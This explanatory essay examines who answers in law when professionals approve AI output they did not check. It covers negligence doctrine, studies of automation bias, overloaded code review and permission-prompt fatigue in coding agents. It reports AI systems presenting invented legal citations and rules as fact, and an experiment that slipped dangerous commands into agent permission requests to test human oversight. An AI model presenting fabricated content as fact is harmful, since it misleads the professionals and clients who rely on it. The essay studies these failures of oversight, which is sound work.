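# The accountability gap when reviewers approve AI output they did not or could not check

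## What professional liability expects of the person who signs

Lawyers, doctors, engineers and accountants answer for the work that goes out under their names, including work others prepared for them. Increasingly, an AI system does that preparation, drafting the contract or analysing the scan before a person approves the result. An *accountability gap* arises when a named person is answerable for AI output but exercised no judgement on it that anyone can explain or test. The *signer* is the person who answers for the work under their name, signature or licence. The *reviewer* is the person an organisation asks to check AI output before anyone uses it. The signer and reviewer are often the same person, but a signer may never have reviewed the work. A *nominal review* is one in which the reviewer approves the output without examining it closely enough to find its errors.

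Suppose a company wants to buy a warehouse and needs to know how long the tenant will keep paying rent. Its lawyer has an AI system draft a forty-page report on the lease. The draft wrongly states that the tenant cannot leave before 2034, although a clause in the lease allows the tenant to leave in 2028. The lawyer approves the draft three minutes after opening it. She may have fallen into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking and judgement. The company buys the warehouse, the tenant leaves in 2028 and the building stands empty. The company sues the lawyer, and its new lawyer asks her what she checked.

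### Four kinds of responsibility

The warehouse lawyer could be held responsible in four ways, each with its own conditions. One is moral responsibility, which concerns whether she deserves blame. She would deserve roughly the same blame if the draft had happened to be right, since she had no way of knowing that it was.

The body that licenses the person who signs can discipline her even if no client lost money. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, as summarised in Gan's *The AI Accountability Reckoning*, a lawyer who relies on an AI tool's output without appropriate verification may breach the duty of competence.

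Judges, by contrast, impose sanctions to protect their own proceedings. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two American lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. (False content that an AI system presents as fact is called a *hallucination*.) The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty and ordered the lawyers to notify every judge falsely named as the author of an opinion. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers over fabricated citations and referred them to the state bar, so the same conduct exposed them to both sanctions and discipline.

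Civil liability compensates clients for losses, so the client has to show a loss and that the lawyer's fault caused it. Most of the publicity about lawyers and AI concerns sanctions, which are a poor guide to civil liability. An invented citation that the other side catches before the hearing may ruin a lawyer's reputation but cost the client almost nothing. The warehouse report was never part of a court case, yet the client's loss could be enormous.

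### Duty, breach, causation, loss

A negligence claim has four elements. The professional must have owed the claimant a *duty* of care and committed a *breach* of it by falling below the *standard of care*, the level of skill and care that the law requires of a competent member of the profession. The claimant must also have suffered a *loss*, and *causation* requires that the breach, rather than something else, produced it. Courts group these elements differently. The Supreme Court of Georgia's *Cox-Ott v. Barnes & Thornburg, LLP* (2025) requires a client suing a lawyer to prove that the client employed the lawyer, that the lawyer failed to use ordinary care, skill and diligence, and that this failure was the proximate cause of damage. A client complaining about a lost lawsuit must show that the client would have won but for the negligence.

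In the warehouse case, duty and loss are easy to prove. Causation is harder, because the company has to show that with a correct report it would have walked away from the deal or paid less. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell point out in *The evolving standard* that English courts also require the loss to fall within the scope of the duty that the professional took on.

Using an AI system does not change who owes the duty. *Mind the Gap* (McNerlin, McArdle and colleagues, 2026) states the position for England and other common law countries: "The act of delegation does not discharge the duty." The English High Court took the same view in *Cork v Smith*, where lawyers had relied on an insolvency rule that an AI system invented. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI x Dispute Resolution* (2026), the judge warned that lawyers cannot outsource legal research or legal reasoning to an AI.

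The argument is usually about breach of duty. In England the starting point is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), which the UK Supreme Court restated in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). A doctor is not negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1998) added that in a rare case a court may reject the professional opinion because it cannot withstand logical analysis. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell apply both *Bolam* and *Bolitho* to professionals generally and to their use of AI, as does the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft legal statement on AI harms.

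*Bolam* fits best where a professional weighs one course against another. Checking a document for errors is a different kind of task, and the nearest medical comparison is probably the reading of scans and slides. The High Court's *Brady v Southend University Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2020) reviews the law on these "pure diagnosis" cases, in which nobody weighs risks against benefits and the reading is usually either right or wrong. The binding authority is *Penney v East Kent Health Authority*. Screeners had reported cervical smears from three women as negative, and all three women went on to develop invasive cancer. The Court of Appeal set three questions for the trial judge:

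- What was there to see on the slide?
- Could a screener exercising reasonable care have failed to see it?
- Could a reasonably competent screener, aware of what a careful one would observe, have treated the slide as negative?

The judge decides the first question as a matter of fact, even if the experts disagree. In *Muller v King's College Hospital* (2017), another judge went further and openly regretted being bound by *Penney*, saying that *Bolam* ought not to apply to pure diagnosis because two experts who disagree about what a slide shows cannot both be right. The same questions apply to the warehouse lease. It contains a clause allowing the tenant to leave in 2028, so the next question is whether a careful property lawyer could have missed it.

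American states set their own standards for doctors, and the details differ. New York's goes back to *Pike v Honsinger* (1898). The New York Court of Appeals' *Nestorowich v. Ricotta* (2002) calls it the "reasonably prudent doctor standard", which means due care, measured against the conduct of the doctor's peers. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose restatements of the law many courts follow, finished a new restatement for medicine. It asks for the skill, knowledge and care that count as competent among comparable providers in a comparable situation, as epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025) reports. It treats customary practice as evidence of what is reasonable, but that evidence does not settle the matter. States can choose whether to adopt the restatement.

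All of these standards are objective. The lawyer in the warehouse case may have sincerely believed the report was fine, but that is no defence if a competent lawyer would have found the clause.

### Why courts protect honest errors of judgement

Professionals have to make decisions under uncertainty, and some of those decisions turn out badly however careful they were. An English court made this point about lawyers in 1767, in a passage that the Supreme Court of Georgia still quotes: "Not only counsel, but Judges may differ, or doubt". Gregson's *Errors of Judgment and the Reasonable Person* describes a valuer who put two oil paintings at £30 to £50. They sold for £840, and then for more than £88,000 after somebody suggested that they were by George Stubbs. The owner sued and lost, because the required standard of skill allows for differing views and even wrong ones.

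In New York this protection takes the form of an instruction to the jury. The jurors hear that an "error in judgment" does not make a doctor liable where the doctor chose what seemed best "after careful evaluation" and a reasonably prudent colleague could have reached the same view. *Nestorowich* shows where the protection stops. A surgeon removing a nine-inch tumour was tying off blood vessels to control the bleeding, and by mistake tied off the artery to the patient's one remaining kidney. Nobody suggested that he had chosen to do so. The New York Court of Appeals held that the trial judge should not have given the instruction, which belongs only where the doctor "considered and chose among several medically acceptable treatment alternatives". Used more widely, it would become "a cloak for professional misfeasance". (The surgeon still won. The majority thought that the mistaken instruction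 had done no harm in his case; one judge dissented, because nobody could know what the jury had made of it.)

The April 2026 ruling in *Burns v Sobieraj*, from the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, is closer to the work of checking. An expert testified that a doctor reviewing a series of lung X-rays had failed to identify an abnormality as potentially cancerous. The jury heard the error-in-judgment instruction and found for the doctor. The appeal court ordered a new trial because there was no evidence that he had chosen between acceptable alternatives. He may still win, but the second jury will have to decide whether a competent doctor could have missed the abnormality. The warehouse lawyer would face the same difficulty, because she did not weigh two readings of the lease and pick the wrong one.

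Lawyers have an equivalent doctrine, which American courts often call *judgmental immunity*. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Judgmental Immunity or "Error in Judgment" Rule Bars Legal Malpractice Liability* (2020) reports an Illinois case in which the doctrine protected a firm whose informed opinion on a new import rule later proved wrong. From 1992, Georgia's Court of Appeals asked only whether the lawyer had honestly exercised professional judgement. On that basis it excused a lawyer who had recommended suing an insurer under Georgia law rather than New York law, and it considered research into that choice unnecessary. In *Cox-Ott*, the Supreme Court of Georgia called "immunity" a misnomer and restored the older test of whether the lawyer used reasonable care in reaching the judgement. Long experience does not prove that a lawyer used such care. The client in *Cox-Ott* still lost on causation.

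English law is looser. In *Whitehouse v Jordan*, a case about a forceps delivery, the House of Lords rejected Lord Denning's statement that a professional's error of judgement is not negligent. It held that the answer depends on whether a reasonable professional would have made the error. Gregson argues that English judges use the phrase "error of judgement" to make room for ordinary human fallibility, sometimes including plain inattention. In *Caswell v Powell Duffryn Associated Collieries* (1939), the House of Lords excused a miner's lapse partly because attention slackens with "constant repetition of the same operation". That reasoning may not help someone who approves AI drafts all day, because the miner was the victim and the issue was whether he shared the blame for his own death. In the 1950s, the appeal courts refused to apply it when an employer tried to excuse a crane driver who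 had injured a colleague. Later cases have excused defendants too, mostly people acting under severe time pressure, such as a police driver in a chase. A reviewer who spends three minutes on a lease report is unlikely to qualify unless something other than habit imposed the hurry.

The law does not always require a professional to have exercised judgement. In *Adams v Rhymney Valley District Council*, a local authority had fitted windows that locked with a removable key. According to a report in Building magazine, Lord Justice Sedley pointed out that nobody at the design stage had considered whether the key might stop people opening a window in an emergency, and he thought that failure was itself negligent. His view did not prevail. Building Law Monthly's *No Negligence in Design of Windows* explains that the Court of Appeal held the authority was not negligent merely because it had failed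 to survey professional opinion, when skilled and careful people had produced the same design. By that reasoning, a signer who approves an AI draft unread commits no breach if a competent professional could have written the same draft. That defence would not cover the warehouse report, because it misstated the lease.

### The three assumptions

When courts excuse an honest error, they are picturing a signer of a particular kind, and the picture has three parts.

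One expectation is that the signer looked into the matter. New York's instruction refers to careful evaluation. Florida's version of judgmental immunity covers a lawyer who acts in good faith and "makes a diligent inquiry", according to Cole, Scott & Kissane's *Second Guessing Immunity for Trial Attorneys*. In California, a lawyer facing a doubtful point must do enough research to make "an informed and intelligent judgment", according to a decision quoted in the Orange County Bar Association's *Are Lawyers Immune From Liability When Making Judgment Calls* (2019).

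The signer was also *competent to judge*. Every version of the standard compares the professional with trained peers, and a careful check protects nobody if the person checking could not have recognised the error. In *Penney* the Court of Appeal said breach would depend partly on the training and knowledge a screener should have had.

Finally, the signer is expected to be able to *say why* the work was approved. No element of negligence requires the defendant to give reasons, and a professional with a poor memory but a sound result will normally be safe. Reasons still matter as evidence. In *Bolitho*, the House of Lords considered whether the experts defending a practice had "directed their minds" to its risks and benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. According to Estates Gazette, *Bolam* probably does not apply at all where a professional went wrong because he never identified a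 risk. Once the claimant has shown a case to answer, the professional usually has to produce evidence of his own.

### How lawyers test them

Documents come first because each side must normally hand over the relevant ones before trial. In the warehouse case, these would include the log with its two times, the draft with no corrections, and the file history showing whether anyone opened the lease that afternoon. They may also include a *prompt and output record*, the stored text of what the user asked the AI system and what it answered. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell expect claims about AI to depend on records like these, including records of how the professional checked the output. They add that reasons for declining to use an AI tool need to be thought through at the time, "not reconstructed later". The same advice would apply to reasons for approving its output.

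In England, a witness normally sets out their evidence before trial in a *witness statement*, a written account that they sign and declare to be true. Solicitors usually help to draft it. At trial it stands as the witness's main evidence, and the opposing barrister then *cross-examines* the witness, asking questions designed to expose gaps and contradictions. American lawyers rely much more on the *deposition*, in which the other side's lawyer questions the witness under oath before trial, usually without a judge present, while a reporter or a recording captures every word. If the witness tells a different story at trial, the lawyer can read the earlier answers back. An English signer therefore has time and help to compose a first detailed account, whereas an American signer often has to give it while being questioned by the opposing lawyer.

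Either way, the questions are much the same: whether she opened the lease, which pages she read, how she normally looks for a clause that lets a tenant leave early, and what would have made her reject the draft. The log can contradict her answer on whether she looked. Her training history and expert witnesses can provide evidence about her competence. Her own testimony may be the only evidence of her reasons, and it can determine which defences she has. In *Scofield v Moreland*, a New York case, a surgeon got the error-in-judgment instruction because he testified that he had chosen among several available ways of correcting a displaced implant, and the patient's own expert agreed that acceptable alternatives existed. A dissenting opinion in another New York case, reproduced on FindLaw, criticises as "an exercise in semantics" the demand that a doctor testify to a conscious choice in so many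 words.

In *McCulloch*, a cardiologist was able to explain her decisions in court. In April 2012 a hospital team asked the cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, to help interpret a patient's heart scan. The technician's report mentioned some collapse of a heart chamber without specifying which one, so she looked for it herself, found a small and brief collapse of the right atrium, and searched for other signs of pressure on the heart. She then saw the patient and recorded her findings and her reasons for not draining the fluid around his heart. He died four days later. At the trial in January 2020, she explained that she had not prescribed anti-inflammatory drugs because he was not in pain and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis. The experts disagreed about whether that was right. The UK Supreme Court held that she was not negligent, because a responsible body of medical opinion supported her. The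 evidence also revealed flaws in her review. She had not noticed from the records that the patient had gone home and come back, and she accepted that her note left out part of their conversation.

### What is missing when nobody judged

There may be no accountability gap here. The warehouse lawyer is identifiable, licensed and quite possibly insured. A tribunal in *Elden v HMRC* (2026), which Vandercruyssen and Drawbell quote, held that responsibility for accuracy rests with the human who relies on AI. Because the standard of care is objective, a court can find a breach without knowing what she was thinking, and the three-minute log, if anything, makes the claimant's case easier to prove.

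The client therefore has someone to sue, but the accountability gap remains because nobody did the review that the lawyer's signature led the client to expect. The client paid for a competent person to compare the report with the lease and decide that it was right, and did not get that. The court also has no decision to examine. Dr Labinjoh had made one, and experts could argue over whether it was reasonable. The warehouse lawyer left only a time stamp, so the trial has to be about the hypothetical review that a careful lawyer would have carried out.

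A signer who skipped a review may escape liability if a proper review would have made no difference. In *Bolitho*, a doctor failed to attend a small boy with severe breathing trouble, and the hospital accepted that this was a breach of duty. The claim still failed because the doctor said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, and the House of Lords accepted that a responsible body of doctors would have made the same decision. Any careful reader could have found the warehouse clause, so its lawyer would probably lose. The result could be different if the error were so deep in the AI system's working that a diligent reviewer would also have missed it. McNerlin and colleagues call the reviewer's realistic opportunity to find the error "the harder question", and expect it to matter in a claim. Without that opportunity, the client may be unable to prove that the missing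 review made any difference. The signer would then owe nothing, despite never having really read the report, and the client would bear the loss.

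## Why reviewers approve AI output too readily

Some reviewers miss errors because they lack the expertise to recognise them. The warehouse lawyer knew how to read a lease and had the lease, but she still approved a forty-page report in three minutes.

Psychologists were studying over-reliance on machines decades before ChatGPT, mostly among pilots and plant operators. Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) recounts Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves people with a job they do badly, which is to watch a machine that nearly always works and take over when it fails in some new way. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention.

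*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes between *errors of commission*, in which a reviewer accepts wrong advice, and *errors of omission*, in which a reviewer misses a problem that the machine did not flag. The difference affects how much work a check takes. The warehouse lawyer made an error of commission when she accepted a false statement about when the tenant could leave. If the draft had never mentioned the tenant's right to leave, she would have had to notice on her own that it was missing.

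### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 participating doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases, but only for a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

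Assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice included planted errors averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group also ranked the right diagnosis first more often (90.5% of cases against 76.1%). These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, each planted error lowered the score by about 28 points on the case where it appeared.

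NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in a trial used ChatGPT, although its use was optional. They had up to twelve and a half minutes per case, so they were not very rushed. The trial had no group without training, so the course may have helped somewhat. It also had no group without AI, so it could not show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports an earlier simulation with 223 health professionals which suggests that it is, since wrong recommendations pushed their accuracy below its starting level.

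A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, although the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. The doctors could evidently do better when shown where to look, but a green light on a wrong recommendation would presumably make them less likely to catch the error.

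The lung specialists in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) did much better. Eight pathologists read cases with and without an AI system, in a randomised order. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 observations (0.6%), and only 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Improvements were more common. These results are compatible with those from Pakistan because the two studies measured different things. In the Pakistan trial, half of one group's advice was wrong by design, so the trial measured how doctors respond to AI errors. The 0.6% is a share of all readings, including the many on which the system was right, so it measures how often a good tool misleads a specialist.

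*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no automation bias in four others. This older literature calls for caution because several of the nine studies used online crowd workers on tasks they knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing something close to their real job showed much weaker effects or none. But experts can also be misled. In an older experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

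### Fluent drafts

A partner who checks a trainee's work rarely rereads every source. She looks for signs of trouble, such as a muddled paragraph, a missing reference or unwarranted hedging. This works fairly well because people who have misunderstood a lease tend to write about it badly. But an AI system can state a wrong date as smoothly as a right one, so she can't rely on the same signs to spot its errors.

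Naito cites research showing that people tend to judge text true when it is easy to process. Many writers infer from this that fluent AI output makes automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

Fluency also makes it harder for reviewers to tell what kind of statement they are reading. Someone reading a thermometer knows that the number is a temperature, but an AI draft mixes facts, inferences and opinions in one even tone. Naito argues that reviewers will still have to sort them even if models improve. For example, the sentence saying that the warehouse tenant cannot leave before 2034 reads the same whether the AI system found a clause that says so or found only that the lease expires in 2034 and inferred the rest.

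Asking the system to explain its output is only a limited safeguard. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) mentions an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not restore their accuracy. For the lease, a clause number that the lawyer can look up would be more useful than a persuasive paragraph about the tenant's commitment to the site, which would only give her more text to take on trust.

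Omissions from a draft are even harder to see. Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, interviewed 16 media professionals who use AI for research and drafting. The tools influence which sources journalists see before there is a story to approve, and the finished text doesn't show which ones they missed. A lease clause that an AI system failed to retrieve would be just as hard to notice.

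### Errors that hardly ever come

Better AI systems make fewer mistakes, so reviewers find fewer for each hour they spend checking. In an experiment that Collins describes in *Human-AI collaboration*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI assistants of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations more blindly and performed worse than those with the poorer AI.

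Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, think an employer would struggle to use pay to stop reviewers from approving AI output too readily. They find that as AI errors become rarer, the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox (summarised in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*).

The rarer errors are, the larger the bonus needed to make checking worthwhile for a reviewer. Suppose a careful check takes effort the reviewer values at $5 and catches 80% of errors, while approving a draft unread catches none. The employer cannot observe effort, so it pays a bonus for each output that turns out to be right. If 5% of drafts contain an error, checking raises the reviewer's chance of earning the bonus by four percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $125 to justify the effort. At an error rate of 1%,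 it must be at least $625, and at 0.1%, $6,250 per draft, which no employer will pay.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that when reviewers' pay depends only on observed accuracy, the amount needed to sustain their effort grows without limit as the AI system's error rate approaches zero. More elaborate bonuses do not solve this problem, and neither do random spot checks or comparisons with other reviewers' answers. Yin, Su and Li propose that the employer plant errors and reward reviewers for correcting them. The incentive then depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than on the AI system's own error rate.

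The model assumes a reviewer who weighs only money against effort, and it leaves out the threat of being sued. If a missed clause would cost a client $1 million, a check that catches 80% of errors saves the lawyer an expected $800 even when only one draft in a thousand is wrong. Insurance and the chance that nobody notices the error reduce that figure, but the lawyer still has a decent financial reason to open the lease. So the paradox explains why people skim low-stakes, repetitive items better than it explains what happened with the warehouse. If the last fifty reports had been fine, the lawyer may have stopped expecting an error.

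### More output than anyone can read

When output gets cheaper, people usually produce more of it. An office might replace its AI system with a better one and then use it for five times as much work. The catch rates here are assumptions, chosen to show what happens if reviewers become less attentive.

| | Old system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs to review | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share containing an error | 5% | 1% |
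| Errors | 50 | 50 |
| Share of errors the reviewer catches | 80% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 40 | 20 |
| Errors let through | 10 | 30 |

The new system is five times as accurate, but the office now releases three times as many errors. Each client is still better off, because the chance that a given output reaches them with an error has fallen from 1% to 0.6%. The firm and its insurer are worse off because they pay for all the errors.

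A drop in the detection rate from 80% to 40% is plausible. At twelve minutes each, 1,000 outputs take 200 hours to review. If the reviewer has the same 200 hours for 5,000 outputs, each gets under two and a half minutes. She will not learn of the drop from her own experience. She used to find an error in every 25 outputs, and now finds one in every 250. If she judges the system by the errors she finds, she will put its error rate at 0.4%, less than half the true figure. Naito argues more generally that institutions respond to the errors they detect, so when detection falls, they also have less evidence to prompt a correction.

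*Flow-by-Flow* treats this as a problem of capacity. The review load is the number of outputs that need review multiplied by the time a proper review of each one takes. Proper review is possible only while this load does not exceed the reviewer time available. Naito assumes that the load grows by a constant percentage each year, while hiring and training add a roughly constant amount of capacity. Under those assumptions, the load always exceeds capacity eventually. If the load grows at 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by only 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% delays it by only 11.4 years.

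AI can also help with reviewing. Under Naito's equations, the crisis would never come if this help made review capacity grow by a constant percentage, as the load does, and at least as fast. Naito answers that a fallible checker itself needs checking, and that a person who approves output relying on an unverified AI reviewer has still not reviewed anything. This is a fair point about who can honestly sign off, but it is less convincing as a prediction about errors, because a second AI system might catch many of them.

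Naito limits the argument to fields where errors do serious harm, no mechanical test can settle whether an output is right, a person or organisation remains answerable, and anyone may submit work. Patent offices and courts meet these conditions. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's figure, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Law firms and hospitals can choose to stay within V × L ≤ C, because a law firm can turn away clients and a hospital's caseload does not jump when software improves. Naito also describes the constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis, so the years in the example illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts.

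### Time pressure, and the effort of saying no

When reviewers have too much to check, they spend less time on each item. Patent examiners offer a natural test, because promotion reduces the hours they have for each application. Research cited by Naito found that promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid. In an extreme case, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna allegedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case when refusing claims in bulk.

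Hurry does not always make people defer to the machine more often, though. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall. A later analysis, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), looks at 560 assessments and asks how often advice moved an expert across a 25% threshold. It happened 67 times. In 29 of these the AI corrected a mistake, and in 38 it talked the expert out of a right answer, which makes an automation bias rate of about 7%. The rate was the same with and without time pressure. What changed was the size of the resulting errors, which grew when the experts had to hurry. (The sample was too small after data cleaning for anything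 beyond descriptive statistics.)

Those experts committed to an estimate before they saw the advice, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the known ways to reduce over-reliance. Most people who approve AI drafts don't form their own view first, so their rate is probably worse than 7%.

Effort may matter as much as time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong annotation when doing so took extra work. Approval software also makes correcting an error more work than approving it. The warehouse lawyer could approve the report with a click, but rejecting it would have meant finding and fixing what was wrong with it.

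### The savings that adoption was meant to bring

Firms mostly buy AI to save money, and their customers know this. An article in Law Journal Newsletters (2026) opens by saying that clients keep asking its author when generative AI will take 20% off their legal bills. A firm that has promised such a reduction has to spend fewer hours on the work, and thorough checking is the most tempting thing to cut.

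*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that AI will often have negligible net value to a lawyer, because any gain in efficiency brings a matching increase in the need to verify. Lawyers owe duties of honesty to clients and courts, and AI systems can be wrong without showing it, so lawyers must manually check whatever the systems produce. The paradox is strongest for important work, where mistakes do the most harm. *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (Yuvaraj, 2025) presents the idea as a hypothesis and applies it to research, drafting and document review.

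Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's rebuttal, objects that the paper it responds to offers no new empirical evidence, and that firms adopt AI for particular parts of a file, where it can bring real gains even if it is useless for legal research. Both sides could be right, because the effort of checking varies enormously with what the reviewer is checking for.

Suppose a lawyer needs four hours to read the lease and write the report herself. An AI system drafts the report in ten minutes and cites a clause for each of its thirty main statements. Checking each statement against its clause takes three minutes, which brings the total to an hour and forty minutes and cuts the client's bill by more than half. This check would have caught the false statement about 2034, but it would not reveal a clause that the draft ignored. To find one, she has to read the whole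 lease, which might take another two hours and reduce the time saved to twenty minutes.

Checking therefore takes much less effort than doing the work when the output points to its evidence, or when a machine can test it, as with a sum or code that has a set of tests. Checking whether anything is missing takes nearly as much effort as doing the work. Yuvaraj's paradox holds for this second kind of task. It also depends on lawyers doing the full check, but the pressure to deliver the 20% encourages them to do only the quick check and sign as if they had also done the full one.

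Researchers have measured doctors' time more carefully than lawyers'. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a 2024 trial with 50 physicians in which those with access to a language model averaged 519 seconds a case and those without it 565, a difference that was not statistically significant. *AI Consilium* describes a later trial of decisions about patient care, in which physicians using GPT-4 took longer but scored higher, so the AI was useful even though it saved no time. The models in these trials are now old.

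### What happened to code review

Software companies have gone further than law firms or hospitals in using AI to do their work. A programmer normally proposes a code change as a *pull request*, and a colleague reviews it before it is added. Since the company's systems record every request, comment and approval, researchers can study how review changes when AI writes the code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and the average developer produced 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the order.

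The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, which, given the growth in volume, implies roughly nine times as many pull requests with no human review. The share that an AI reviewer covered rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviews with a written comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

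The median reviewer kept commenting on about three reviews a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. It looks very much as if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention to give. This does not prove that the silent approvals were reviews in name only, because a reviewer who reads a change closely and finds nothing wrong may also approve it without comment.

Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and even dipped slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it gives some support to the view that the lost reviews were mostly a formality. But it is little evidence that the remaining reviews were any good, because somebody has to notice a fault before anyone reverses the change, and fewer people were now looking. He et al. warn that reversals miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The AI reviewers may also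 have kept the rate steady by catching faults that humans no longer caught. Neither a steady reversal rate nor AI review would help a developer explain, a year later, why she approved a particular change.

In one of their comparisons, which matched changes by the same developer in the same month and adjusted for size, the AI-authored changes drew about 9% more human comments and spent about 20% longer in review. This is evidence against the idea that people trust AI code too much. Reviewers had less attention for all code, whether or not AI wrote it.

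*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar but less clear pattern across 224 organisations working on AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI throughout the period, and the rate for pull requests with a trace of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest.

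Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, surveyed 100 developers at five companies, who reported spending a median of about three hours a week on review. Nearly half (47%) expected to spend more within five years, and many predicted they would have a large volume of AI-written code to read. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. A review recorded as human may therefore rest on an AI system's description of the code.

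### Clicking "approve"

Coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks by themselves, often ask permission before they run a command. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is weak evidence that users approve too readily, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, and this contrast is stronger evidence. Plans come up less often and concern something users have opinions on, while permission requests can arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day. OpenAI also reports that users of its agent approve commands they do not fully understand, and attributes this to fatigue, lack of expertise or both.

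Many users opt out of some or all approval requests. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

In an experiment, Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in the humans doing badly, because it was promoting an automatic checker to replace these approvals, and it reports that the checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and a developer guarding a real customer database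 might well be more careful. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and most people who approve such requests at work don't have that to keep them alert.

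## Approving work one lacks the expertise to check

Suppose the AI system's report on the warehouse had also included two pages about groundwater, concluding that solvents once leaked by a nearby factory had not reached the site. The lawyer could have found the tenant's right to leave by spending an afternoon with the lease, but even after a month with the groundwater pages she might not know whether they were right, because she has never learned how water moves underground.

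The simplest way to tell these failures apart is to ask whether more time would have helped. Lighter workloads, better pay and planted errors can make a competent reviewer look harder, but they don't help someone who would not recognise the error on reaching it. The lawyer's mistake was agreeing to approve the groundwater pages at all. The records are also misleading here, because a log showing two hours on those pages would make her look careful, although her approval would be no more reliable than after three minutes.

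A reviewer who did not understand the groundwater pages could not use that as a defence to a civil claim, because the standard of care is objective. Lotz and Wenzel (2026) write in *Research with AI Agents* that "only those who are actually able to check can bear responsibility", which is appealing as a view about blame but does not match this legal standard.

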